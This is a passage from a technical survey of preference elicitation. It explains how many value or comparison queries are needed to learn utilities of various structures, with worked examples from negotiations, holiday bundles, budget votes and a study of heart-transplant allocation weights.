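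A's utility has this form because all its terms are positive. The mediator first asks about the full contract, which is worth 16. Without call-outs it is worth 10, and without parts as well it is worth 2. Removing the technician too would leave nothing, so the technician alone is a "task" worth 2. On the second pass, the mediator subtracts that 2 wherever there is a technician and finds that parts alone are worth 3. The third pass ends at parts and technician together, because subtracting 2 and 3 leaves a value of 5 that disappears if either item is removed. On the fourth pass, the mediator finds that call-outs are worth 6, which accounts for the full 16. Since it can reuse answers, it has asked six questions, two more than when it knew in advance which terms interacted.

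The saving is much larger when there are more items. With n items and m tasks, each task takes at most n queries to find, so the total is at most mn + 1. An elicitor needs at most 1,001 queries to learn the values of twenty medicines that draw on fifty patents, even if some medicines require thirty patents.

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number further when each group is small. For s groups of at most d items each, its method takes a number of queries that grows as sd log(n/d), because it removes many items at once. Suppose the elicitor knows what all fifty patents are worth together and asks what they are worth without patents 1 to 10. The answer is the total value of the medicines that require none of those ten, and the difference between the two values is the total value of the medicines that require at least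 one. The elicitor keeps splitting the medicines in this way and drops any part whose total is zero. When a part contains only one medicine, the elicitor records that medicine and subtracts its value from later answers. The idea comes from *group testing*, in which a laboratory pools many samples so that one negative result clears them all.

With twenty medicines that each require at most three patents, sd log₂(n/d) is about 240, although the formula leaves out a constant factor. Not much improvement is possible, because Erginbas and colleagues prove, by counting the possible functions, that the number of queries any deterministic method needs grows at least as fast as sd log(n/d)/log s. They tested their method on reconstructing digital circuits and networks of chemical reactions in cells, some with more than a thousand components, but not on anyone's preferences.

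The method allows negative terms, so it can handle some substitutes. But it requires that no collection of terms sums to exactly zero. If one did, the elicitor would drop a part that still contained nonzero terms. Amounts drawn at random from a continuous range almost never cancel, but amounts that people round to the nearest hundred dollars might. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method could work without this requirement, and how to adapt theirs to answers that contain errors.

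The method also asks its questions one at a time. A second version uses more queries, on the order of sd² log n, but sends them in batches, and the number of batches doesn't depend on the number of groups. This could suit an agent that would rather answer thirty questions in one sitting than one a day for thirty days.

### Trees of sums and maxima

Sums of terms describe complements compactly but can be very clumsy for substitutes. Suppose Alice has fifty hotel rooms to choose from and will use only the best one she gets. Written as a sum of terms, her utility has a nonzero term for each of the 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible groups of rooms. It is much simpler to write it as the maximum of fifty numbers.

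Zinkevich and colleagues therefore also study utilities written as a tree of operations. A SUM adds the values of its branches, and a MAX takes the highest. Each item appears in the tree only once, so they call these *read-once* formulas.

Suppose Alice has one free day in Hawaii. A helicopter tour (H) would take up the whole day. A boat trip (B) in the morning and snorkelling (S) in the afternoon would fit together, and a concert (C) in the evening would fit with anything. The program starts with none of this information. It queries the value of each item alone, and Alice answers $90 for H, $60 for B, $50 for S and $40 for C. Then it queries the value of every pair.

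| Pair | Alice's value | Sum of the two single values | Larger single value | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, B | 90 | 150 | 90 | MAX |
| H, S | 90 | 140 | 90 | MAX |
| H, C | 130 | 130 | 90 | SUM |
| B, S | 110 | 110 | 60 | SUM |
| B, C | 100 | 100 | 60 | SUM |
| S, C | 90 | 90 | 50 | SUM |

The last column shows the operation at the point where the two items' branches meet. The program can now work out the tree from the top down:

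1. It draws a graph with one point per item and a line between two items if their operation is MAX. Here the lines are H–B and H–S.
2. If the graph is in separate pieces, the top operation is SUM and each piece is a branch. The concert has no lines, so the tree is a SUM of C and something made from H, B and S.
3. If the graph is in one piece, the top operation is MAX. To find the branches, the program swaps lines and gaps, and takes the pieces of the new graph. H, B and S are in one piece. After the swap, the only line among them is B–S, so the branches of the MAX are H alone, and B with S.
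4. It repeats this inside each branch. B and S have no line in the original graph, so their operation is SUM.

The method works because two items in different branches of a top SUM never have a line between them, while two items in different branches of a top MAX always do. The result is MAX(H, B + S) + C, which the program can use to calculate the values of the five bundles it never queried. For example, all four items together are worth 110 + 40 = $150.

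With four items, the method takes ten queries to learn fifteen values, which is a small saving. The saving grows with the number of items, since the method always takes n + n(n − 1)/2 queries. Fifty items take 1,275 queries, the same number as for 2-wise dependent utility.

SUM and MAX can't express complements, so Zinkevich and colleagues add an ALL operation, which adds up the values of its branches but gives zero if any of them is zero. A trip to Hawaii might be written as ALL(flight, hotel). Querying single items and pairs is no longer enough, because a trip that requires a flight, a hotel and a transfer is worth nothing without all three.

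To handle this, the elicitor first considers only whether each bundle has any value. SUM and MAX then both act as "or", since one valuable branch is enough, and ALL acts as "and". An earlier algorithm by Dana Angluin, Lisa Hellerstein and Marek Karpinski finds the tree of "ands" and "ors" using a number of queries that grows as n². The elicitor then splits each "or" back into SUMs and MAXes by testing pairs as before, but a branch deep in the tree may show no value by itself. To learn how two Hawaiian hotels combine, for example, the elicitor includes a flight to Hawaii in every bundle it asks about, so that the hotels' value shows. It leaves out flights and hotels for the Bahamas, because Alice would take only one of the two trips, and a better Bahamas trip could hide how the Hawaiian hotels combine.

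This second stage takes fewer than 2n(n − 1) queries, and finding the items' values takes at most 3n more, so the total still grows as n². Some of those values are arbitrary. If a flight and a hotel are worth $1,000 together and nothing separately, the elicitor can divide the $1,000 between them in any way without changing any bundle's value.

Zinkevich and colleagues extend the result to operations that involve counting, and the number of queries remains polynomial. For example, Alice might find a holiday worthwhile only if she can go out on at least three nights, or she might want no more than three nights out, so only the best three add value.

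The elicitor can also handle an agent whose utility only approximately fits a tree of SUMs and MAXes, with every bundle's value within δ of what the tree gives. It loosens its test, treating a pair as a MAX if the pair is worth at most 2δ more than one of the two items alone. It also ignores any item worth less than 5δ, because it couldn't classify such an item reliably. The error in the learned value of a bundle is then below 6δ for each item in it, plus δ. For Alice's four-item bundle, worth about $150, this bound is $25 if δ is $1, but $125 if δ is $5.

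### Angluin's shoes

Angluin showed in 1988 that if items may appear twice in the formula instead of only once, elicitation with value queries can take exponentially long, even when the formula is short. Blum and colleagues illustrate this with an example about shoes.

There are n items, which make up n/2 pairs of shoes. A buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that contains at least one complete pair, however many pairs it contains. The buyer will also pay $1 for one special bundle with exactly one shoe from each pair, chosen by tossing a coin for each pair. The elicitor knows all of this except how the coins fell.

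If the elicitor asks about a bundle that contains a complete pair, the answer is $1 whatever the special bundle is, so it learns nothing. It must therefore ask about bundles with at most one shoe from each pair. Such a bundle is worth $1 if it is exactly the special one, and zero if even one shoe is missing or from the wrong foot. The elicitor can't tell from a zero how many pairs it got wrong, so each query tests only one of the 2^(n/2) candidates. The elicitor needs at least 2^(n/2 − 1) queries on average, even if it chooses them at random. For fifty shoes, that is about 17 million queries.

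A short description of the buyer's preferences doesn't guarantee that value queries can find them quickly. With fifty shoes, the description lists 25 pairs and one special bundle, and 25 bits are enough to identify that bundle.

The difficulty comes entirely from the rule that the buyer pays for only one thing. Suppose the buyer instead had toolbox preferences and would pay $1 for each pair plus another $1 for the special bundle. All fifty shoes would be worth $26. Removing the left shoe of the first pair breaks up that pair, so the value falls to $25 if the special bundle uses the right shoe, and to $24 if it uses the left. Asking one such question for each pair reveals the special bundle in 25 queries.

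Blum and colleagues give another hard case that is even simpler to describe. An agent wants at least a certain number of items and doesn't care which, except that one set of exactly that size is worth nothing. With fifty items, an elicitor needs at least 1.2 × 10¹⁴ value queries in the worst case to find that set.

These results are for learning the function exactly, and in both examples almost all the queries are needed to find one unusual bundle. An elicitor that ignored the special bundle of shoes would be wrong about one bundle out of about 10¹⁵, and by only $1. Blum and colleagues note that functions like the shoe buyer's are easy to learn approximately if the elicitor also sees the values of randomly chosen bundles. Whether one missed bundle matters depends on which bundles the agent is likely to be offered.

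### When the elicitor does not know the structure

Each of the efficient methods works only if the elicitor knows what form the agent's utility takes. For example, an elicitor that assumed Alice's utility was 2-wise dependent would ask only for her ten values for singles and pairs. Both the 2-wise formula and the tree fit all ten answers perfectly, but the 2-wise formula predicts that the helicopter tour, boat trip and snorkelling are worth $90 together, when Alice values them at $110.

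Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, prove that if an elicitor can learn each of two classes of utility functions in polynomial time using value queries, it can also learn their union in polynomial time. The elicitor therefore doesn't have to know which class the agent's utility function belongs to.

The elicitor can run both methods and compare the results. If they produce the same function, the elicitor is done. If not, the two functions give different values to some bundle, and asking about that bundle eliminates at least one of them. For Alice, the eleventh question would be about H, B and S together, and her answer of $110 rules out the 2-wise formula. In general, the total number of queries is at most the sum of the two methods' counts plus one. Finding the bundle may take a lot of computation,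 but it takes none of the agent's time. If a method receives an answer that is impossible for its class, or exceeds its maximum number of queries, the elicitor can rule out that class immediately.

An elicitor can add a third and a fourth class in the same way, but not exponentially many. For the shoe buyer, each possible special bundle could be its own class, with only one function and so nothing to learn within it. The buyer's preferences then belong to a union of 2^(n/2) of these trivial classes, and the elicitor's entire task is to find the right one.

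The elicitor also needs the agent to belong to at least one of its classes. If Alice had valued the three activities at $100, her answer would have ruled out both formulas. But an agent outside both classes might give answers that fit one of the formulas, and the elicitor would then infer a wrong value for some other bundle without detecting the error.

### What makes a structure easy

The table compares the structures for fifty items.

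| What the elicitor knows about the agent's utility | Value queries | With 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| It depends only on how many items are in the bundle | n | 50 |
| It is additive | n | 50 |
| It is a toolbox preference with 20 tasks | at most 20n + 1 | 1,001 |
| It is 2-wise dependent | n + n(n − 1)/2 | 1,275 |
| It is a tree of SUMs and MAXes | n + n(n − 1)/2 | 1,275 |
| It is 3-wise dependent | about n³/6 | 20,875 |
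| It is a shoe buyer's | at least 2^(n/2 − 1) on average | about 17 million |
| Nothing | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

A structure is easy if each answer restricts the values of many other bundles. The first row is the clearest case, because only the number of items matters, so one query about any 25 items gives the value of all 126 trillion bundles of that size. In an additive utility, the value of one item is part of the value of half of all bundles. The shoe buyer is at the other extreme, because an answer of zero for one candidate rules out that candidate but doesn't change the relative likelihoods of the others.

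It also helps if the answers are amounts and not just "something" or "nothing", because the toolbox method uses amounts to subtract the tasks it has already found. Erginbas and colleagues point out that if the elicitor learns only whether a bundle contains at least one valuable group, the number of questions must grow roughly as (s/d) raised to a power proportional to d. The shoe buyer's answers are always $0 or $1, so the elicitor learns no more than that from them.

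Knowing that a utility is subadditive doesn't make it easy to learn from value queries. A utility is *subadditive* if two separate bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their values, which rules out complements. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 result that any deterministic method using polynomially many value queries will, for some subadditive functions, misjudge the value of some bundle by a factor of nearly n, where n is the number of items. If extra items never reduce a bundle's value, an elicitor can guarantee a factor of n by asking for the value of each item, since a bundle is worth at least as much as its best item and at most as much as all its items added up. So in the worst case, polynomially many further queries barely improve on those n.

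Černý and colleagues study an elicitor that can ask only a few questions. They keep a range of possible values for every bundle and choose questions that are likely to narrow the ranges most. Suppose four items are worth $10 each and $24 together, that the agent's utility is subadditive, and that extra items never reduce a bundle's value. Any pair is then worth between $10 and $20, and any three items between $14 and $24. If the elicitor asks about the first two items and the answer is $12, the ranges of three other bundles narrow as well. The other two items must be worth at least $12, because all four are worth $24 together, and the first two with either of the others are worth at most $22.

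Černý and colleagues tested ways of choosing value queries on simulated functions of five and ten items, after giving the elicitor the values of the single items and the full set. Their main method picks questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the total width of the ranges of possible values, on average over functions like the agent's. It left clearly less uncertainty than random questions did, and with five items it came close to the best possible set of questions. Random questions also did reasonably well, which they take as a sign that the simulated functions had a lot of structure. Planning the questions took one minute with five items and twenty hours with ten, because the program had to keep track of every bundle. That may be worthwhile if computing time is plentiful and answers are hard to get, but the method can't work for fifty items.

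## How many comparison queries different preference structures need

The answers to q yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2^q rankings, so an elicitor needs at least log₂ N answers to be sure of finding the right one among N possible rankings. An agent can rank m options in m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 ways. The eight contracts in the maintenance negotiation have 40,320 possible rankings, which is more than 2¹⁵, so a mediator who knows nothing about how A values them needs at least 16 comparisons to be sure of finding A's ranking.

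The mediator can come close to this minimum by placing the contracts one at a time. It compares each new contract with the middle one of those already in order, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. Eight contracts take at most 17 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. Fifty options take at most 237, and no method can guarantee fewer than 215. For m options, both numbers grow roughly as m log m. To do much better, an elicitor needs information that rules out most of the m! rankings.

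### Options on a line

When a committee sets a budget, each member probably has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, which means that the options lie on a line and, on each side of the favourite, the agent prefers options closer to it. Suppose the committee can choose any of eight budgets, from $100,000 to $800,000 in steps of $100,000. A member whose favourite is $300,000 must prefer $400,000 to $500,000, but may rank $100,000 above or below $600,000 because those two are on opposite sides of the favourite.

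A member's least favourite budget must be at one end of the list, either $100,000 or $800,000. With that one removed, the next worst must be at one end of what remains, and so on until one budget is left. That makes seven two-way choices, so only 2⁷ = 128 of the 40,320 rankings are single-peaked. With m budgets there are 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings, and an elicitor needs at least m − 1 comparisons to tell them apart.

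Conitzer gives a method for an elicitor that knows the order of the options on the line. For example, a member might rank the budgets, in thousands of dollars, as 300, 400, 200, 500, 600, 100, 700, 800.

1. The elicitor finds the favourite by bisection. The member prefers 400 to 500, so the favourite is 400 or less. The member prefers 300 to 200, so it is 300 or 400, and a third question settles on 300.
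2. The second choice must be next to the favourite, so the elicitor asks about 200 and 400. The member prefers 400.
3. The elicitor keeps comparing the nearest unranked budget on each side. The member prefers 200 to 500, then 500 to 100, 600 to 100, and 100 to 700.
4. No budgets are left on the lower side, so 700 and 800 follow in that order without further questions.

This took eight questions. For m options, the method never takes more than m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. The limit is therefore nine questions for eight options and 54 for fifty.

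Building the ranking from the bottom up has a slightly better guarantee. The elicitor compares the two ends of the list, ranks the worse one below the other remaining options, removes it from the list and repeats. This takes exactly m − 1 comparisons, the fewest any method can guarantee. Conitzer's method can finish much sooner, though. If a member's favourite is $100,000, the first three answers determine the whole ranking. His method also finds the favourite first, which is useful when the elicitor needs nothing else.

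### When the elicitor does not know the order

Candidates in an election have no given positions on a line, and Conitzer points out that voters might object if the organisers chose them. Without a known order, finding the first voter's ranking takes the full m log m comparisons, because every ranking is single-peaked on some line. But if all the voters share one line, the first ranking limits what the others can be. It fits only 2^(m−2) orders of the candidates, not counting mirror images, and each order allows 2^(m−1) rankings. The next voter therefore has at most 2^(2m−3) possible rankings, a number whose base-2 logarithm grows in proportion to m.

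Conitzer's method for this case takes at most 4m − 6 comparisons. In the paper's example, six candidates stand in the order e, c, b, f, a, d, which the elicitor doesn't know. The elicitor knows that the first voter's ranking is a, d, f, b, c, e and has to find the second voter's, which is c, e, b, f, a, d.

- *The favourite.* The elicitor goes through the candidates one by one, always keeping the better one. Five comparisons show that the second voter's favourite is c.
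- *The candidates between the two favourites.* A candidate lies between a and c exactly when the first voter prefers it to c and the second voter prefers it to a. The first voter prefers d, f and b to c, so the elicitor asks the second voter to compare each of them with a. The answers show that b and f lie between. The two voters must rank everything from a to c in opposite orders, so the second voter's order is c, b, f, a.
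- *The rest.* The elicitor inserts d and e, starting with the one the first voter ranks higher. It compares each with the candidate currently in last place. The second voter likes d less than a, so d goes last. The voter prefers e to d, so the elicitor searches for e's place from the top and finds it just below c.

The last step needs few comparison queries because once the elicitor places a candidate by searching from the top of the ranking, any candidate inserted later must rank below it. The search therefore never covers the same part of the ranking twice.

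The example took eleven comparisons, which is also the maximum for placing six candidates by bisection. The method's guaranteed maximum of 4m − 6 comparisons is lower than bisection's only when there are more than 25 candidates, and the difference at fifty is modest, 194 against 237. In Conitzer's simulations, the method took about 3m comparisons on average.

### When distance decides

Some agents have their own position on the line and rank options purely by distance from it, as people choosing a meeting place along a road might. An agent prefers the left of two options if the agent is to the left of their midpoint, and the right one otherwise. The m options have m(m − 1)/2 midpoints, which cut the line into at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 segments, and all agents in the same segment have the same ranking. Eight options therefore allow at most 29 such rankings.

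An elicitor that knows the options' exact positions can find the agent's segment by bisection. In an example from Conitzer, five options are at 2, 42, 46, 78 and 92 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the agent is at 52. The elicitor first asks the agent to compare 2 and 92, whose midpoint is 47. The agent prefers 92, so it is above 47. It then prefers 46 to 78 and 42 to 78, so it is below their midpoints, 62 and 60. No other midpoint lies between 47 and 60, so the ranking must be 46, 42, 78, 92, 2. This takes three questions, while five options in an arbitrary order need at least seven. For m options, the method takes at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ questions.

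| What the elicitor knows | Possible rankings of m options | Comparisons that are enough for 50 options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | m! | 237 |
| Another agent's ranking, and that both are single-peaked on the same line | at most 2^(2m−3) | 194 |
| The order of the options on the line | 2^(m−1) | 49 |
| The exact positions, and that the agent ranks by distance | at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 | 11 |

The saving in the last row depends on the demanding assumption that people rank budgets by distance from their own position. The committee member above has single-peaked preferences but doesn't meet this assumption. If the member ranked budgets by distance, preferring 300 to 400 would put their position below 350, while preferring 600 to 100 would put it above 350.

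The elicitor also has to know the positions almost exactly. Conitzer gives an example in which the options lie at about 10, 20, 30 and so on to the left and right of zero, each known to within 1, and every agent is within 1 of zero. Every agent ranks the two options near 10 first, then the two near 20, and so on, but the order within each pair depends on small differences the elicitor doesn't know. In the worst case, earlier agents' answers don't help, and the elicitor has to ask every agent about every pair, which takes nm/2 questions for n agents and m options.

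### Everyone's ranking, the group's ranking or the winner

If an odd number of agents have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority votes between pairs of options never form a cycle, so they produce a consistent ranking for the group. Conitzer shows that finding this ranking for n agents and m options can take at least (n + 1)m/4 comparisons, even if the elicitor knows the order of the options on the line. In the example with pairs of options on either side of zero, the elicitor has to find the majority's choice in each of the m/2 pairs, and to be sure of it, the elicitor must ask at least (n + 1)/2 agents about each pair.

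Finding only the winner takes far fewer comparisons. The winner is the median of the agents' favourites. Any option to its left loses to it, because more than half of the agents have their favourite at the median or further right, and the same holds in the other direction. The elicitor therefore needs to find only each agent's favourite, which takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons per agent.

With 101 agents and 50 options, learning every agent's ranking takes 4,949 comparisons, learning the group's ranking can take at least 1,275, and finding the winner takes at most 606. With 500 options, the three figures are 50,399, 12,750 and 909. Learning only the group's ranking reduces the number of comparisons by just a constant factor, while the number needed to find the winner grows slowly as options are added.

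This gap between the goals depends on the preferences being single-peaked. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2005 that when agents can have any ranking, finding the winner under several common voting rules can take on the order of nm log m bits. Learning every agent's complete ranking takes the same number of bits, up to a constant factor.

### Voters who almost fit, and lines that branch

Conitzer knew of no empirical study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked, and expected this to vary a lot between elections. Single-peaked preferences seem more likely for budgets than for candidates, since voters may also care about a candidate's charm, or may agree with a candidate on economic but not social questions.

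If only some agents are exceptions, the elicitor can check its results. It treats each agent as single-peaked, works out a ranking, and asks the agent to compare each option with the next one down. If all m − 1 answers agree with the ranking, the ranking is correct. Otherwise, the elicitor sorts the options from scratch. With fifty options and one exceptional agent in ten, this takes about 122 comparisons per agent on average, counting 49 to find the ranking, 49 to check it, and a tenth of the 237 for sorting from scratch. When exact positions are known, checking raises the count from 11 comparisons to 60, which cancels most of the advantage of knowing them.

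Small exceptions within one agent's preferences can cause large errors. Conitzer imagines eight candidates, numbered from left to right, and a very left-wing voter who is a friend of candidate 5. The voter's ranking is 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, which is one swap away from single-peaked. The top-down method first compares 4 with 5. The answer makes the voter look right-wing, and the method ends with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8. A method that works from the bottom instead compares 1 with 8, then with 7, and so on. It produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, with only 4 and 5 in the wrong order.

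Options can also lie on a tree, which is a line with branches. For example, people choosing a meeting place on a branching railway network might prefer closer stations along every route. Dey and Misra (2016), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, study preferences that are single-peaked along every path through the tree. They show that learning one agent's ranking is possible with on the order of m log ℓ comparisons, where ℓ is the number of end points, and that some trees with ℓ end points require that many. Their method cuts the tree into separate lines, ranks the options on each line, and merges the results.

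A single line has two end points, so the number of comparisons is proportional to m, as before. The other extreme is a star, where every station but one is the end of its own branch. The agent's favourite is either the central station or an end station, and in the second case the central station must come second. The remaining stations can be in any order. That leaves 2(m − 1)! possible rankings, so the elicitor saves very few comparisons. With eight stations, it needs at least 14, compared with 16 when any ranking is possible.

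The number of end points matters more than other features of the tree. Dey and Misra find trees that need as many comparisons as arbitrary rankings, up to a constant factor, even though at most three lines meet at any station. As on a line, choosing one station for the group takes fewer comparisons than learning everyone's ranking. On any tree, the elicitor can use a number of comparisons per agent proportional to m to find a station that no majority would swap for another.

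### Bundles

Ten items form 1,024 bundles, and finding an agent's ranking of them takes about 8,800 comparisons if any order is possible. An elicitor can reduce the work by comparing only bundles that differ in one item. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, study preferences where the agent's choice about one item may depend on what else is in the bundle. If each choice can depend on all the other items, the elicitor needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 answers for n items. If each choice depends on at most k other items, the paper's lower bound falls to (n − k)2^k + 2^k − 1. For fifty items, the bound is 99 answers when k = 1 and 195 when k = 2.

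Such answers don't produce a full ranking. In the maintenance negotiation, A would rather have each term than not, whatever the rest of the contract contains. The mediator would learn this but not whether A prefers call-outs and parts (110) to parts and a technician (011).

Additive utility helps more, because it connects the values of bundles that differ in several items. Suppose the mediator knows that B's utility is additive and that every term costs B something. The mediator can order the three terms by cost with at most three comparisons. It then only needs to ask whether call-outs, the most expensive term, are worse for B than the other two together. B prefers call-outs, which cost it 4, to parts and a technician, which together cost it 5. So at most four comparisons reveal B's ranking of all eight contracts.

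The number of comparisons needed grows faster than the number of items. An agent with additive utility can rank the bundles of n items in 2^Θ(n²) ways, so the elicitor needs at least on the order of n² yes-or-no answers. Only n value queries would reveal the whole utility function, because each value carries many bits.

The n² figure comes from counting the possible rankings geometrically. An agent's n item values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. For any two bundles, the points at which they are equally good form a flat boundary, and the agent's preference between them depends on which side of it the agent's point is. There are fewer than 3ⁿ such boundaries, since each item can be in the first bundle only, in the second only, or make no difference. They divide the space into at most about 3^(n²) regions, each with its own ranking. The true number can't be much smaller,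 because an additive utility can divide the bundles into those better and those worse than the empty bundle in 2^(order n²) ways.

*Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) proves a general theorem about finding which region a point is in. Applied to bundles, the theorem gives a method whose number of questions grows as n² log n, within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. In each round, the elicitor asks on the order of n log n questions about a random sample of the unsettled bundle comparisons. The answers logically imply the answers to about half of the remaining comparisons, so a number of rounds proportional to n settles all of them.

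Some of these questions are unusual because they ask the agent to compare the strength of two preferences, such as whether B prefers one contract to another more strongly than it prefers a third to a fourth. If B's utility is additive, it can answer by comparing pairs of contracts, one for this year and one for next year. For example, B might choose between providing call-outs in both years, which costs it 8, and providing parts and a technician this year and parts alone next year, which costs it 7. The first option includes call-outs twice and the second includes parts twice, which is impossible in a choice between two ordinary bundles.

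Without such questions, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of items. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, count the *facets* of regions of this kind, which are the flat faces that separate a region from its neighbours. Some regions have at least F(n + 1) facets, where n is the number of items and F is the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Crossing a facet changes only the agent's choice between two particular bundles and between pairs that add the same items to both. An elicitor restricted to ordinary bundle comparisons therefore needs a separate question for each facet, which could mean more than 20 billion questions for fifty items.

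The same thing happens on a smaller scale if Alice is choosing one of n flights and one of n hotels, and her value for a trip is the sum of her values for its flight and hotel. Her n² trips have only n^O(n) possible rankings, so the counting bound is on the order of n log n questions. But Michael Fredman showed in 1976 that finding her ranking by comparing one trip with another takes on the order of n² questions in the worst case. If Alice can also compare pairs of trips with other pairs, the method of Kane and colleagues needs only on the order of n log² n. How close an elicitor can get to the counting bound therefore depends on the questions it can ask.

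Alice's program may only need to learn which packages she would accept, not her full ranking of them. If it asks her to accept or reject packages one at a time, it may have to go through all 2ⁿ, even if her utility is additive. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the program can also ask which of two packages she prefers, about n² questions are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Comparisons help this much because each package has a short description, a list of n yes-or-no items. The paper also constructs sets of options with only three attributes, measured very finely, where the program has to ask about nearly every option even with comparisons.

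### Bundles with diminishing returns

Many agents value an extra item less when they already have others. Utilities with this property are *submodular*. They belong to the larger class of subadditive utilities, which are hard to learn even from value queries, as the previous section described.

For submodular utilities over n items, the method of Balcan and colleagues predicts choices reliably only if one bundle is worth at least √n times as much as the other (about seven times for fifty items). The number of randomly drawn bundles it needs grows as n/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of pairs on which the method may fail. No method using a polynomial number of samples can reduce the factor much below the cube root of n (about 3.7 for fifty items). For subadditive utilities in general, the best possible factor is about √n.

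The factor comes from approximating the utility by the square root of an additive function, which is possible to within a factor of √n for every submodular utility that never falls as items are added. The method learns to separate high-value bundles from low-value ones by adding up item weights, which is reliable only if their values differ by more than the approximation error.

More structure lowers the required factor. If having other items never reduces an item's value by more than a fifth, a factor of 1.25 is enough. If interactions involve at most k items, as in k-wise dependent utility, the method needs no gap, but the number of samples grows as n^k. Using comparisons instead of values does not seem to be the main obstacle. Balcan and colleagues note that no known method estimates submodular utilities to within a factor better than √n, even from the actual values of sample bundles.

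### Weights on attributes

When an agent's utility is a weighted sum of d attributes, the elicitor can find the weights to within an error of ε with a finite number of comparisons, but not exactly. If the weights add up to 1, d − 1 of them are free, and each can take roughly 1/ε distinguishable values. That makes about (1/ε)^(d−1) possibilities, so the elicitor needs on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons. For six attributes and an error of 0.05, the estimate is about 22, ignoring constant factors. The bisection method of Ge and colleagues, which adjusts the amounts of the attributes until the agent's choice flips, comes close to this minimum.

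Predicting an agent's answers is easier than learning its weights, so the choice of questions matters. Ge and colleagues show that if the agent makes no mistakes and the options have m attributes, about m/ε random comparisons are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of its answers to further questions of the same kind. But if one option in every question is better on every attribute, it is possible to predict every answer without learning anything about the weights.

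Ge and colleagues also extend their method to agents who sometimes make mistakes, by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows as 1/(p − ½)², where p is the probability of a correct answer when the difference in utility is the smallest the elicitor needs to detect. Lowering p from 60% to 55% therefore quadruples the number of repetitions.

Instead of finding one weight at a time, a common alternative is to track the whole region of weights that fit the answers so far and choose questions that cut it roughly in half. Marketing researchers have used this *polyhedral method* since the early 2000s, but without a guarantee of how fast the region shrinks. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves a region thin in one direction and still long in another.

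Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, avoid this by first choosing a cut and then finding the comparison that makes it. In each round, their method finds the smallest ball containing the region and makes cuts through its centre at right angles to one another. With three attributes, the region is two-dimensional and a round takes two questions. The two cuts leave at most a quarter of a disc, which fits inside a disc with 71% of the original radius. Nine rounds, or 18 questions, are therefore enough to reduce the radius to a twentieth. In tests on simulated agents, the method converged about as well as the older one. Wei and colleagues also use comparisons between lotteries to adapt it to a single attribute, such as money, with a curved utility function.

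### Learning weights for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) combine two methods and test the combination on people. The first phase uses up to 30 questions to narrow the region of possible weights. This usually works quickly but can stall before reaching the required precision.

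The second phase starts with millions of candidate outcomes, each a list of attribute levels scaled to the same length. An agent's favourite of these is the one whose levels are in proportion to its weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. The elicitor asks the agent to rank a small random sample of the candidates, then removes every candidate that the answers prove to be worse than the best in the sample. It repeats this until few enough remain to compare one by one. The guaranteed upper limit on the expected number of questions grows roughly as d² log²(1/ε), which is well above the minimum, but the first phase usually leaves much less to do.

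In simulations with six attributes, the combined method needed fewer questions than either phase alone and about as many as the method of Ge and colleagues. Asking 250 random questions was not enough to reach the required precision. When the simulated agents made mistakes, the combined method's error was 30% lower than that of Ge and colleagues' method without repeated questions. A likely reason is that a single mistake can permanently exclude the true weight when a method bisects one weight at a time.

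Zilberstein and colleagues then asked people how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Earlier studies had asked which of two patients should have priority. In this study, participants chose between two possible results for the whole system over a year, or answered that the two were too close to call. The results differed in six ways, listed here with the average weight participants gave each.

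| Objective | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplants within a year of joining the list | 0.12 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 |
| Shorter distances for donor hearts to travel | 0.04 |

The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. That average is less than twice the rough minimum of 22, but it excludes people who gave up, typically after about eight questions. Participants also disagreed a lot. Their weights on waiting-list survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

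To check the weights, the researchers asked each participant ten more random questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those too close to call. Most of the misses involved small differences. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when a prediction counted as wrong only if it put the rejected option ahead by more than 0.1. The misses could come from participants' mistakes or from preferences that a weighted sum can't express. To test the second possibility, the researchers gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations. For the 13 participants who had written explanations, the best language model predicted 79.2% of the answers, and the weighted sum predicted 82.3%.

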